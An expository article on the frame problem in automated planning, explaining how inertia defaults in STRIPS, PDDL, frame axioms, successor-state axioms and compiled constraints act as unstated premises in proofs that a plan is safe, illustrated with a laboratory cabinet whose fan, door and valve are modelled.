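# Inertia defaults as unstated premises in proofs that a plan is safe

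## Plans, planning models and the frame problem

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planning program works on a *planning model*, which describes the part of the world that matters for the task. The model specifies the facts that can change, their initial values, and each action's requirements and effects. An action's description lists only what the action changes, and the program treats everything else as unchanged. This convention, called the *inertia default*, keeps descriptions short because most actions leave most things unchanged.

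People also use planning models to prove that a plan is safe before carrying it out. Such a proof relies on the inertia default at almost every step. Suppose that a plan starts a ventilation fan and opens a valve some steps later. A proof that the valve is never open without ventilation has to assume that nothing done in between stops the fan. Usually nobody writes down or checks this assumption, because the inertia default supplies it automatically. The proof can therefore be logically valid even if the real fan has stopped.

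### States, fluents and actions

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) set out much of the vocabulary, along with the *situation calculus*, a logical language for worlds that change through actions. It defines a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody will ever describe a situation completely, the paper notes, so a program has only some facts about it. The paper defines a *fluent* as a function that takes a situation and returns a value. "It is raining at this place" is a fluent because it is true in some situations and false in others. In a planning model, a fluent is a fact or variable whose value can change over time.

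A *state* of a planning model lists the values of the model's fluents at one moment. It contains far less than a situation because it leaves out whatever no fluent records. Even so, the number of states grows quickly as fluents are added. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning about Action and Change* that ten light bulbs, each on or off, give 1,024 states. Describing the flip of one switch state by state would mean going through all of them, whereas the natural description is that the flip changes one bulb and, implicitly, leaves the other nine alone.

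An *action* has two short lists. Its *preconditions* are what must hold for the action to be possible, and its *effects* are the fluents it changes and their new values. In the simplest case, a *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, but McCarthy and Hayes also allowed loops and tests (in one of their examples, a man walks until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street"). Carrying out a plan in the model produces a series of states. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, while a *safety property* must hold in every state the plan passes through. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues mention such objectives alongside ordinary goals. For example, someone supervising a furnace or a patient in intensive care wants certain conditions to continue to hold.

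### A small laboratory

Take a laboratory cabinet with a fan, a door, a place for a sample and a valve. Its planning model has four fluents: fan-on, door-open, sample-in and valve-open. All four are false at first. There are four actions, and each makes one fluent true:

- start-fan makes fan-on true;
- open-door makes door-open true;
- load-sample makes sample-in true, and has the precondition door-open;
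- open-valve makes valve-open true.

The plan runs the actions in that order. The goal is for sample-in and valve-open both to be true at the end, and the safety property is that the valve is never open while the fan is off. The open-valve action has no precondition, so the model allows it even when the fan is off. Safety therefore depends entirely on the order of the steps and on the fan staying on once it has started.

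The table follows the plan through the model. Bold marks a value that comes from the effect of the action in that row.

| After | fan-on | door-open | sample-in | valve-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | false | false | false | false |
| start-fan | **true** | false | false | false |
| open-door | true | **true** | false | false |
| load-sample | true | true | **true** | false |
| open-valve | true | true | true | **true** |

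The table has sixteen entries below the starting row, and the actions' effects determine four of them. Whoever fills in the table copies the other twelve from the row above. Each copied entry is a *no-change claim*, meaning that a particular action leaves a particular fluent as it was. Completing the table requires all twelve claims, but the proof that the plan is safe uses only some of them.

Checking the plan against the table is easy. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, separates two problems that any such check has to solve. The executability problem is whether the actions can follow one another. Here that depends on whether door-open is true when load-sample is due to run, and it is. The projection problem is whether a given statement holds after a given sequence of actions. Solving it for the whole plan shows that the goal is met, because sample-in and valve-open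 are both true in the last row. Checking the safety property requires solving it again for every row. The valve is open only in the last row, and the fan is on there.

A *plan validator* is a program that tests whether a plan is executable and reaches its goal in the planning model. If there is a safety property, the validator also tests it in each state along the way. McCarthy and Hayes described an early example, a "Missouri program" with the motto "Show me", which would not look for strategies or proofs itself. The experimenter would give it the steps of a proof, and the program would check them and, if they were correct, carry out the strategy. A *verified plan* is a plan that has passed a validator's check or that comes with a logical proof of the same facts. Both methods use only the planning model, so the validator reads the word "true" in the column for the fan but does not check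 the fan itself.

McCarthy and Hayes recognized this gap. They used a function, *result*, for the situation that an action leads to, but conceded that speaking of a definite outcome for an action that will not take place is only an approximation. They concluded that the function is defined "only in certain representations of the world". They considered this a flaw in the formalism, but it also means that a safety proof using the function covers only those representations.

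### What the effects leave open

McCarthy and Hayes discovered the need for no-change claims when they tried to prove that an ordinary plan works. One person wants to talk to another, so he looks up the number in the telephone book and then dials it. They wrote down what seemed to be the premises: the caller has the book and a telephone, the other person is at home and listed, looking up a listed number gives the caller the right number, and dialling the right number leads to a conversation if the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home.

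The conclusion does not follow, because the premises place the other person at home and the telephone in the caller's possession only in the starting situation, and the dialling happens one situation later, after the lookup. No premise rules out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the premise about lookups that the other person stays where he is and the caller keeps what he has, though they called these additions "quite ad hoc".

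The laboratory runs into the same obstacle at its second step. Given that start-fan makes fan-on true and that open-door makes door-open true, is the fan on after both? A conclusion follows logically only if it holds in every world that fits the premises. A world in which opening the door stops the fan fits these premises perfectly well, so they leave the question open. What closes it is a *frame axiom*, a no-change claim written out as a formula. With do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, an arrow for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the frame axioms for open-door and the fan are:

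fan-on(s) → fan-on(do(open-door, s))

¬fan-on(s) → ¬fan-on(do(open-door, s))

There are two inertia defaults, one for true fluents and one for false ones, because an action's stated effects don't imply that either kind persists. Lifschitz gives an example in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, in which Bob enters a room while Alice is inside and Carol is outside. By common sense, Alice is still inside afterwards and Carol is still outside, but neither conclusion follows from the fact that people who enter a room are then in it. Lifschitz defines the *frame problem* as the problem of describing a changing domain without explicitly specifying which conditions the actions leave unaffected.

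The number of frame axioms is a reason to avoid writing them out explicitly. With A actions and F fluents, there are A × F action-fluent pairs, and each may need two axioms, one to keep a true fluent true and one to keep a false fluent false. Soutchanski therefore puts the worst case at about 2 × A × F, and Ansari (1995), in *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models*, gives the same order of magnitude. McCarthy and Hayes wrote *mn*, for *n* actions and *m* fluents, without the factor of two. The difference depends only on how fluents are represented. If a fluent takes a value, such as an object's colour, rather than being true or false like fan-on, a single axiom ("whatever the colour was, it still is") covers every case.

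For the cabinet, 2 × A × F is 32. Four of the sixteen action-fluent pairs are real effects, which take only four axioms to describe. The other twelve pairs need 24 frame axioms. A model with 100 actions and 200 true-or-false fluents could need close to 40,000 frame axioms, and each further fluent could add another 200.

Writing frame axioms also requires working out the conditions under which each one holds. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque's *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives a frame axiom for dropping an object and the fluent "broken". Dropping an object can break it, so the axiom covers only objects that aren't the one dropped or aren't fragile. Soutchanski lists accuracy among the difficulties because the person who writes the axioms must think of all of them.

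### Brevity and truth

One can ask how to write all these claims briefly, and whether they are true of the cabinet, the toaster or the warehouse that the model describes. Nearly all the technical work on the frame problem has addressed the first question, with considerable success.

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes sketched a remedy in which the modeller attaches fluents to a "frame" and describes an action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". This default was hard to express in logic. An ordinary logic cannot hold a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with the rule that moving a thing does not change its colour, which fails when someone moves the thing into a pot of paint. Some early attempts to build the default into logic also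 failed on tiny examples; in one, a loaded gun could become unloaded while its owner waited. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution in ordinary logic that uses one axiom for each fluent and one for each action's preconditions. By Soutchanski's count, this replaces 2 × A × F axioms with F + A, or eight for the cabinet, not counting the formulas that say differently named actions are different.

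The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", which seems right, within limits, for the task of stating no-change claims briefly. Soutchanski restricts Reiter's solution to simple, deterministic, sequential and instantaneous actions in worlds where no constraints link fluents. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) separates the representational frame problem, which he takes Reiter's axioms to solve, from an inferential one that remains. This distinction also concerns how no-change claims are handled, not whether they are correct.

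Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues state that the frame problem arises from how one encodes actions, not from the choice of fluents used to model the system. Suppose the cabinet's door has a safety switch that cuts power to the fan when the door opens. Then "open-door leaves fan-on as it was" is false, whether it is written as one of 24 frame axioms or only implied by a compact notation. Reiter's solution rests on a *completeness assumption*, that the listed effects are all the ways in which a fluent can change. Bacchus and colleagues introduce it as the supposition that whoever describes the domain has written down every effect. The compact axioms do not state this assumption; *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes it as implicit in them.

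Brevity can also make a model's false assumptions harder to find. Ansari's thesis contains a planning model of a toaster, built to generate operating instructions and warnings about burns. One of its axioms has every component drop to 20 °C at the instant the toast pops up. This is false, as Ansari says beside the axiom, calling it a simplification. A reader concerned about burns can find the axiom and object to it. In a compact model, a false assumption that something stays unchanged has no line of its own, because the mistake is an omission, such as forgetting the switch on the door.

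The claims are hard to defend wholesale on the ground that most things stay put when somebody acts, because whether most facts survive an action depends on which facts one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so that flicking one switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The example is deliberately artificial, but a modeller makes the same kind of choice when settling on four fluents for a cabinet. Even if most facts do persist, that justifies the default for a robot making tea, which can try again if a spoon turns out to have been in the cup it moved, but not for a safety proof, which needs particular claims to be true. If eleven of the cabinet's twelve claims hold but the one about the fan is false, the plan may still be unsafe.

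Each inertia claim, or at least each kind of claim, therefore has to be justified by knowledge of the equipment. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, which offers its own compact encoding, suggests that the ultimate limitation may be the lack of any uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain. Whether opening the door affects the fan can be checked in the wiring diagram, or by opening the door and watching whether the fan keeps turning.

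## How STRIPS and successor-state axioms keep unmentioned facts unchanged

A planning program copies the old state and edits the copy, so any fact the edit does not change carries over. It rarely reasons about whether those facts stayed the same. The technique goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970) while they were still programming it for a robot that would move about and rearrange objects.

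### Editing the old state

Nilsson and Fikes were reacting to a system by Cordell Green that treated planning as theorem proving. Green's program needed frame axioms, such as the axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. If a plan depended on the position of a box, the program might have to prove again after every move that the box was still there. STRIPS used its theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether an action was possible or the state satisfied the goal. To get from one state to the next, it used what Nilsson and Fikes called a "special extra-logical mechanism".

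The mechanism works from two lists in each action's description. The *add list* contains the facts that the action makes true, and the *delete list* contains the facts that nobody can count on once the action has run. The program checks the precondition, copies the old state, removes whatever is on the delete list and puts in whatever is on the add list:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

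The minus sign removes elements from a set, and ∪ combines two sets. In the simplified version that planners use today, a state is the set of true fluents, and any fluent not in the set is false.

The cabinet's plan starts from the empty set, ∅, because all four fluents are false. None of the plan's actions has anything on its delete list, so the states are:

- after start-fan: (∅ − ∅) ∪ {fan-on} = {fan-on}
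- after open-door: ({fan-on} − ∅) ∪ {door-open} = {fan-on, door-open}
- after load-sample: {fan-on, door-open, sample-in}
- after open-valve: {fan-on, door-open, sample-in, valve-open}

The description of open-door has an empty delete list and an add list with one entry. The fan is still on after open-door because the subtraction removed nothing, and the valve is still closed because the union didn't add the fact that it is open. These two steps replace the two kinds of frame axiom for every action and every fluent at once. But an empty delete list looks the same whether the modeller traced the cabinet's wiring or never thought about the fan.

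PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard input language for planners and plan validators, and it follows the STRIPS rule that facts an action doesn't mention stay unchanged. Its syntax merges the add and delete lists into a single effect, where "not" before a fluent marks a deletion, but the next state is computed with the same set operation as in STRIPS.

It is possible to write the update as a formula. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, gave a single axiom for the whole of STRIPS. Leaving out the case where the precondition fails, it is:

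db(p, result(a, s)) ↔ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ add(p, a, s)

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The expression db(p, s) means that proposition p is in the database belonging to situation s. This axiom is hard to dispute because it describes what a program does to its own database. McCarthy mentions that one could add a second axiom, that whatever is in the database also holds in the situation, and this one is open to dispute. If opening the door cuts the fan's power but the database still lists the fan as powered, the second axiom is false, even though the first still describes the program correctly.

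Nilsson and Fikes knew that copying could leave stale facts. Suppose the program infers from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores this conclusion. When the robot pushes one box away, the delete list includes the box's old position but may not include the stored conclusion. Nilsson and Fikes therefore required every derived fact to carry a record of the basic facts it depends on, so that it is dropped when any of them is deleted. The record covers only dependences that somebody has put into the system. McCarthy reports a related observation by Vladimir Lifschitz that adding a true proposition to a working STRIPS system can make it inconsistent later, if no action deletes the proposition when it stops being true.

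### Keeping a property if that is consistent

Reiter's *frame default* of 1980 moved inertia from the program into the logic. As Lifschitz presents it, the rule concerns something that has a property before an action. If it is consistent to assume that the thing still has the property afterwards, one may conclude that it does. For people in a room, with 0 for the time before the action and 1 for the time after it, the rule is:

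from In₀(x), if it is consistent to assume In₁(x), conclude In₁(x)

A second rule of the same form keeps people outside who were outside.

In Lifschitz's example, Bob enters a room. The first rule keeps Alice inside because nothing in the axioms implies that she has left, and the second keeps Carol outside in the same way. The second rule does not apply to Bob, who was also outside. Under the axioms, anyone who enters a room is in it afterwards, so assuming that Bob is still outside would contradict them.

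The definition is circular, since what one can consistently assume depends on the conclusions already drawn from the other defaults. Reiter dealt with this by testing whole sets of conclusions. A set is an *extension* of the theory if applying every default whose assumption is consistent with the set produces the same set again. A theory may have several extensions, and a statement follows from the theory only if it belongs to all of them.

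The default is checked for consistency only against the written axioms. It keeps the cabinet's fan running through open-door unless those axioms imply that the fan stops, so the conclusion can rest on what the modeller doesn't know. The default has one clear advantage over written frame axioms. If the modeller learns about the door switch and adds an axiom that opening the door stops the fan, the default no longer implies that the fan keeps running, and nothing else needs editing. A frame axiom saying that the fan keeps running would contradict the new axiom until someone found and removed it.

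A related method, which minimised change, failed on a very small example. McCarthy had proposed calling every exception to inertia "abnormal" and then considering only those models (ways of making all the axioms true) in which no smaller set of abnormalities was possible. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on what became known as the Yale shooting scenario. A man is alive, and somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at him. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills, which counts as an abnormality because the man stops being alive. In the intended model that is the only abnormality. In a second model, the only abnormality is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man survives. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both models are minimal, and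 the method cannot determine whether the man survives. The fault was in the logic, since the axioms described the story correctly and waiting does not affect the gun in it. The method compared sets of abnormalities without regard to the order of events, and preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible removes the unwanted model.

Hanks and McDermott also restated the problem in Reiter's default logic, but Lifschitz points out that they used a default about abnormality rather than the frame default itself. He says the frame default later returned through logic programming, where it is written as an ordinary rule for a particular fluent. In some languages, the modeller declares fluents inertial one by one.

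No such repair helps with the cabinet's door switch, because the axioms leave out that cause. Hanks and McDermott touch on this kind of problem when they discuss the order of events. They say that if several years had passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. A logic that keeps facts true until something ends them includes no information about how long guns stay loaded.

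### From effect axioms to a successor-state axiom

Another response to the Yale shooting problem was to list, for each kind of change, everything that can cause it. Andrew Haas proposed this in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name *explanation closure* in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990). Under one of Schubert's axioms, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, then it put the object down or dropped it. So if the robot only walked, it must still be holding the object.

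To apply this to the cabinet, suppose there is a fifth action, stop-fan, which turns the fan off and which the plan does not use. There are two effect axioms for fan-on:

(1) a = start-fan → fan-on(do(a, s))

(2) a = stop-fan → ¬fan-on(do(a, s))

They settle what happens to the fan under two of the five actions and leave the other three open. Explanation closure adds two more axioms:

(3) fan-on(s) ∧ ¬fan-on(do(a, s)) → a = stop-fan

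(4) ¬fan-on(s) ∧ fan-on(do(a, s)) → a = start-fan

By (3), if the fan was on before an action and is off after it, the action was stop-fan. With a further axiom that makes differently named actions distinct, we can prove that the fan keeps running when the door opens, because if it stopped, open-door would be the same action as stop-fan.

The four axioms together are equivalent to a single one:

(5) fan-on(do(a, s)) ↔ a = start-fan ∨ (fan-on(s) ∧ a ≠ stop-fan)

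To see why (5) follows, first suppose its right-hand side is true. If the action is start-fan, the fan is on afterwards by (1). If the fan was on and the action is not stop-fan, the fan stays on, because by (3) only stop-fan can turn it off. Now suppose the fan is on after the action. By (2), the action was not stop-fan. If the fan was on before, the second alternative in (5) is therefore true. If it was off before, the action was start-fan by (4), so the first alternative is true.

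Formula (5) is the *successor-state axiom* for fan-on. Every fluent F gets one of the same form:

F holds after a ↔ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false

McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS has the same form, with "add" for what makes F true and "deleted" for what makes it false. Because McCarthy's axiom is about a database and (5) is about the fan, a fact about fans can refute (5) but not McCarthy's axiom.

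Going from (2) to (3) adds the assumption that nothing else turns the fan off. Under axiom (2), the fan goes off if the action is stop-fan, and under (3), only if it is. A cabinet whose door switch cuts the power satisfies (1) and (2) but violates (3), so the closure axioms don't follow from the effect axioms. Given (3) and (4), the rest is ordinary logic. The proof that the valve is never open without ventilation relies on (3). It doesn't need (4), which rules out the fan's coming on through some other action, because extra ventilation cannot violate that safety property.

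Reiter (1991) made this step routine in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*. Its subtitle describes "a simple solution (sometimes)" and a result about regression, a proof method that works backwards through a plan. As Schubert (1994) summarises the idea in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Reiter concentrates on cases where the completeness assumption holds for the known effect axioms, so a program can read the closure axioms off the effect axioms and combine the two into successor-state axioms. The modeller writes (1) and (2), and the program supplies (3) and (4).

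### Schubert's doubts

Schubert admired Reiter's construction but kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate in his own work. Closure axioms are often criticised because they need rewriting whenever the modelled world gets richer. In a simple world a wall changes colour only if somebody paints or papers it, but in a richer one somebody might also spray, tile or panel it. Schubert replied in his 1994 paper that effect axioms have the same weakness. Painting can fail because the paint has dried out or the brush is the wrong size, yet most people still write an axiom saying that painting a wall changes its colour.

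That is a fair defence of closure as a method, but in a safety proof a wrong closure axiom is probably harder to notice than a wrong effect axiom. People tend to watch for whether an action does what they wanted, so they are likely to notice when an effect axiom is wrong. If a closure axiom is wrong, the action changes something that nobody had connected with it.

Schubert's more serious doubt is about the automatic step from "if" to "only if". His main example is a robot that can move next to a chosen object. By the effect axiom, going to the first of two neighbouring windows puts the robot next to that window. If this is the only kind of action that changes what the robot is next to, the automatic step implies that the robot can come to be next to the second window only by going to it. That is false, because a robot going to the first window may stop between the two and so be next to both.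 In a footnote for readers who would accept the claim as a default, Schubert supposes that the first window has its blinds drawn, the second does not, and a sniper is waiting across the street. A robot assumed to be next to only the first window could then be exposed through the second.

Schubert replaces the false axiom with a weaker one, under which the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to something that isn't far from it. We can then prove that a robot that went to the first window is not next to a distant door, while whether it is next to the second window remains open, as it should. Rearranging the effect axioms could not have produced this axiom, because it contains additional knowledge about rooms and robots. In 1994, Schubert concluded that the completeness assumption breaks down in realistically complex domains and even in some simple ones.

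Closure axioms of this weaker kind can also control the copying that STRIPS does. After each step of a plan, Schubert's procedure looks up the closure axioms that mention the action just taken as a possible explanation. The action could have changed only the facts that those axioms govern, so the procedure tries to prove that each of them has changed or that it has not. If both attempts fail, it marks the fact with a question mark, and no later step may copy it. All other facts carry over as in STRIPS. This copying is sound if the closure axioms are true. Schubert proved that plain copying gives every correct answer and no incorrect ones for one relation, what a stationary robot is holding, as long as the preconditions of the plan's steps are provable.

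The notation itself contains a further assumption, since do(open-door, s) stands for the situation that results when opening the door is the only action anyone takes. Schubert noticed how strong this assumption is when he applied one of his own closure axioms to the world at large. Under that axiom, objects change location only when the robot walks, so nothing anywhere moves sideways while the robot picks up a box. He thought this was reasonable for a robot in a closed-off world but unreasonable for a world with other agents.

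Schubert's 1994 paper uses the name *action closure* for the assumption that we know all the relevant actions that took place. In the situation calculus no axiom states this assumption, because each situation is defined by the actions leading to it. In a notation that refers to clock times, one has to state it separately. Schubert argues that a planner can often be practically certain of it, for example by arranging to be the only agent on the scene. If it turns out that a prankster came out of the closet and repainted the wall, the planner revises its record of what happened. In the cabinet example, if a colleague switches off the fan while the door is opening, axiom (3) still holds, and the mistake is to treat the resulting situation as do(open-door, s).

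### Compiling constraints into effects

So far the modeller has had to list every effect of every action. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, calls this difficult if not impossible in complex domains. Lin gives the example of a large C program, where it is hard to say what else changes when one pointer gets a new value, even though the principle is simple: any other pointer to the same memory location changes too. Lin's system lets the modeller write this principle once, as a constraint on states, and works out the indirect effects of each action.

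An ordinary logical constraint is not enough for this because it has no direction. "If the door is open, the fan is off" is logically equivalent to "if the fan is on, the door is closed", so starting the fan could equally close the door. Lin therefore uses *domain rules*, which specify that one condition causes another. For the cabinet's safety switch, the rule is that an open door causes the fan to be off.

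The system takes one action at a time and writes an equation for each fluent. A fluent is true afterwards if the action or some rule makes it true, or if it was true before and neither the action nor any rule makes it false. Conditions in the rules refer to the state after the action. For open-door, two of the equations are:

door-open after ↔ true

fan-on after ↔ fan-on before ∧ ¬(door-open after)

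Substituting the first into the second gives "fan-on after ↔ false", so the fan is off once the door is open, whether or not it was on before. In STRIPS, fan-on now goes on the delete list of open-door. Running the plan again gives, in turn, {fan-on}, {door-open}, {door-open, sample-in} and {door-open, sample-in, valve-open}. The valve is open with the fan off, so a validator testing the safety property will reject the plan.

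This one rule replaces a separate check of every action that might open the door. If somebody later adds another action that opens it, the system will also derive that action's effect on the fan. Lin still requires the modeller to write preconditions that keep effects and rules from contradicting each other, so start-fan now needs the precondition that the door is closed.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, does something similar for a simplified power plant. One of her constraints says that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a header, which feeds the boiler. When somebody turns the pump on, three minimal changes would each satisfy the constraint: water starts to flow, the power supply breaks down, or the pump breaks down. Anyone who knows about machinery will pick the first. McIlraith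 gets this result by letting a constraint change only what its "then" part describes. If these dependences are not circular, a program can turn constraints and effect axioms into successor-state axioms.

The result again depends on completeness, here the assumption that a fluent changes only through the effect axioms and constraints that define it. McIlraith regards "an informal appeal to a completeness assumption" as a shortcoming of her method, and addresses it by proving that, under a consistency condition, the same axioms follow from a formal policy of minimising change. When the model has no constraints of this kind, the policy yields Reiter's axioms. The proof gives the method a stronger logical basis, but it does not address whether a particular pump or fan has causes of change that nobody listed.

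Her plant also shows how heavily an unstated no-change claim can depend on physical assumptions. In her model, water keeps flowing after the pump is turned off, and no axiom is needed to keep it flowing, because none makes turning off the pump stop it. Her reason is that flowing water creates a siphon, and only stopping the siphon ends the flow. In a plant without a siphon, the same axioms would wrongly imply that water was still flowing to the boiler after the pump had stopped and the header had begun to run dry.

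Compilation recovers only the indirect effects that follow from written constraints. Without the rule about the door switch, Lin's equation for the fan under open-door is "fan-on after ↔ fan-on before", which still claims that opening the door leaves the fan unchanged.

### Where a reader could object

If the cabinet has the door switch but its model does not mention it, each encoding leads to the same false conclusion, that the fan is on after open-door. The encodings differ in whether a reviewer can point to a false statement in the model.

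| Encoding | What keeps the fan on | What the reviewer can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Written frame axioms | An axiom about open-door and fan-on | That axiom |
| STRIPS and PDDL | The set operation that computes the next state | Nothing in the action's description |
| Reiter's frame default | A general rule, and the lack of any axiom against it | The rule, but no claim about this door and this fan |
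| Explanation closure | An axiom listing what can stop the fan | That axiom |
| Successor-state axiom | The clause "fan-on held before and a is not stop-fan" | The axiom for fan-on |
| Compiled constraints | The same kind of clause, written by a program | The program's output; every rule the modeller wrote may be true |

Written frame axioms are the easiest to dispute one at a time, but there are so many that a reviewer could easily miss a false one. Explanation closure requires much less reading. Axiom (3) amounts to "only stop-fan turns the fan off", which an electrician can reject without knowing anything about planning. The successor-state axiom has the same content but is less convenient to review, because it combines what the modeller knew about start-fan and stop-fan with the assumption that no other action affects the fan, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

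## Where the assumption enters a proof that a plan is safe

For the cabinet's four-step plan, the model implies twelve no-change claims, but a proof that the plan is safe needs only three of them. An electrician with limited time would want to check those three first. We can find them by *regression*, the backward method of proof named in Reiter's subtitle.

### Working backwards from the valve

Regression uses the successor-state axioms to replace a statement about the state after an action with an equivalent statement about the state before the action. Repeating this moves the statement back through the plan until it turns out to be true or false, or until it concerns only the initial state, whose values the model lists.

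Let s₀ be the initial state, and let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the states after start-fan, open-door, load-sample and open-valve. In the last state, the safety property is:

valve-open(s₄) → fan-on(s₄)

The action open-valve makes valve-open true, so what remains to prove is fan-on(s₄). By the successor-state axiom for fan-on, only start-fan and stop-fan can change the fan. The last action was open-valve, so fan-on(s₄) is equivalent to fan-on(s₃). The same reasoning leads back to the first step:

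- fan-on(s₄) ↔ fan-on(s₃), because open-valve leaves the fan as it was;
- fan-on(s₃) ↔ fan-on(s₂), because load-sample leaves the fan as it was;
- fan-on(s₂) ↔ fan-on(s₁), because open-door leaves the fan as it was;
- fan-on(s₁) ↔ true, because start-fan turns the fan on.

Only the last line uses an action's effect, and the other three are no-change claims. The same lines show that the fan is on in s₁, s₂ and s₃, so the safety property holds there too. It holds in s₀ because the valve is closed at the start.

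To prove the goal, we must also assume that open-valve leaves the sample where it is, because the sample was loaded one step before the last action opened the valve to reach s₄. Proving that the plan is executable requires no such assumption, since load-sample requires an open door and the action just before it opens the door. The table shows how the proof handles all sixteen pairs of a step and a fluent.

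| Step | fan-on | door-open | sample-in | valve-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start-fan | effect | unused claim | unused claim | unused claim |
| open-door | claim used for safety | effect | unused claim | unused claim |
| load-sample | claim used for safety | unused claim | effect | unused claim |
| open-valve | claim used for safety | unused claim | claim used for the goal | effect |

Eight of the twelve no-change claims could be false, and the plan would still be safe and reach its goal. One example is the claim that loading the sample doesn't make the door swing shut.

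The claims a proof needs depend on the order of the steps as well as on the safety property. If the plan were open-door, load-sample, start-fan, open-valve, the proof would again need three claims, but only the one about open-valve and the fan would be the same. The fan is now off during the first two steps, so it no longer matters whether opening the door stops a running fan, but the proof needs open-door and load-sample to leave the valve closed. If the door has a safety switch that cuts power to the fan while the door is open, this plan fails too. But the false statement is now the effect listed for start-fan, and somebody who presses the button and hears nothing will probably notice.

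Regression stops when a claim is missing. Without a claim about open-door, the proof would stop at fan-on(s₂) and would not settle whether the plan is safe. If the model includes the door switch, fan-on(s₂) reduces to false, which proves the plan unsafe.

### Lifschitz's soundness theorem

Regression establishes what follows from the axioms. To conclude anything about the cabinet, we also need to know how the model relates to what the real actions do. Lifschitz proved a theorem about this relation for STRIPS in 1987. Abdulaziz and Lammich reconstructed his theorem in Isabelle/HOL in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018). Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and a small program, the kernel, checks every inference. The formal text is part of their 2020 collection, *AI Planning Languages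 Semantics*.

The theorem compares the program's *world model*, the set of facts it stores and edits, with the states the real actions produce. Each real action is represented by a function f from the state before the action to the state after it. f may be undefined for some states, because an action can be impossible. An *atom* is a basic statement, such as fan-on, that is either true or false in a state.

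An action's description is *sound* for f if it meets the following conditions. Whenever the precondition holds in a state s, f must give a next state s′, and for every atom p:

(i) if p is true in s and is not on the delete list, p is true in s′;

(ii) if p is false in s and is not on the add list, p is false in s′;

(iii) if p is on the add list, p is true in s′;

(iv) if p is on the delete list and not on the add list, p is false in s′.

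The add list may contain only atoms. Conditions (iii) and (iv) require the listed effects to occur. Conditions (i) and (ii) are the inertia default for true and false atoms, respectively, and cover every atom that the description leaves out.

Suppose that every description is sound for its real action and that the initial world model is correct, meaning that the facts in it are true and all other atoms are false. If the program accepts a plan and computes a final world model, then by the theorem the real actions can be carried out in the planned order, and the final world model is correct for the resulting state.

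The proof goes through the plan one action at a time. Suppose the world model is correct before an action. The program has checked the precondition against the world model, so the precondition also holds in the real state, and f gives a next state. If an atom is in the new world model, either the action added it, and (iii) makes it true in the real state, or it was already there and the action did not delete it, and (i) keeps it true. If an atom is missing from the new world model, either the action deleted it, and (iv) makes it false, or it was already missing and the action did not add it, and (ii) keeps it false. The world model is therefore correct after the action, and the same argument applies to the next one.

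The theorem concerns the state at the end of a plan. But the first few steps of an accepted plan are themselves an accepted plan, so the theorem also covers the states along the way, as a safety property requires.

Abdulaziz and Lammich added condition (ii) to Lifschitz's version because, unlike him, they allow "not" in preconditions, and a program can rely on a fact being false only if false facts stay false. The reordered cabinet plan would need this condition to support the claims that the valve stays closed.

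The theorem does not apply to a cabinet with a door switch. The real function for open-door takes the state in which only fan-on is true to the state in which only door-open is true. Fan-on was true before the action and is not on the delete list of open-door, so condition (i) requires it to be true afterwards, but it is false. The description is therefore not sound for the real action, and the theorem implies nothing about the plan.

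Soundness is stricter than a particular safety proof requires. It covers every atom and every state in which the action is possible, so even the harmless error about the door swinging shut would make the description of load-sample unsound. The theorem would then not apply to a plan that is in fact safe. The condition is this strict so that one can check it for each action separately, before anyone has chosen a plan or a safety property.

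### How the premise becomes a definition

To apply the theorem to a real cabinet, someone would have to show that conditions (i) and (ii) hold for its door, fan and valve. The formal text, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, also contains a version for PDDL that does not require this check.

It avoids the check by defining f. Given a state, f forms the set of atoms true in it and tests the action's precondition. If the precondition holds, f applies the planning model's own update, the set operation from STRIPS, and turns the result back into a state. Condition (i) then holds because removing the delete list removes only atoms on that list, and condition (ii) holds because inserting the add list inserts only atoms on that list. The proof needs only that each description is well-formed, for example that it uses declared predicates with objects of the right types.

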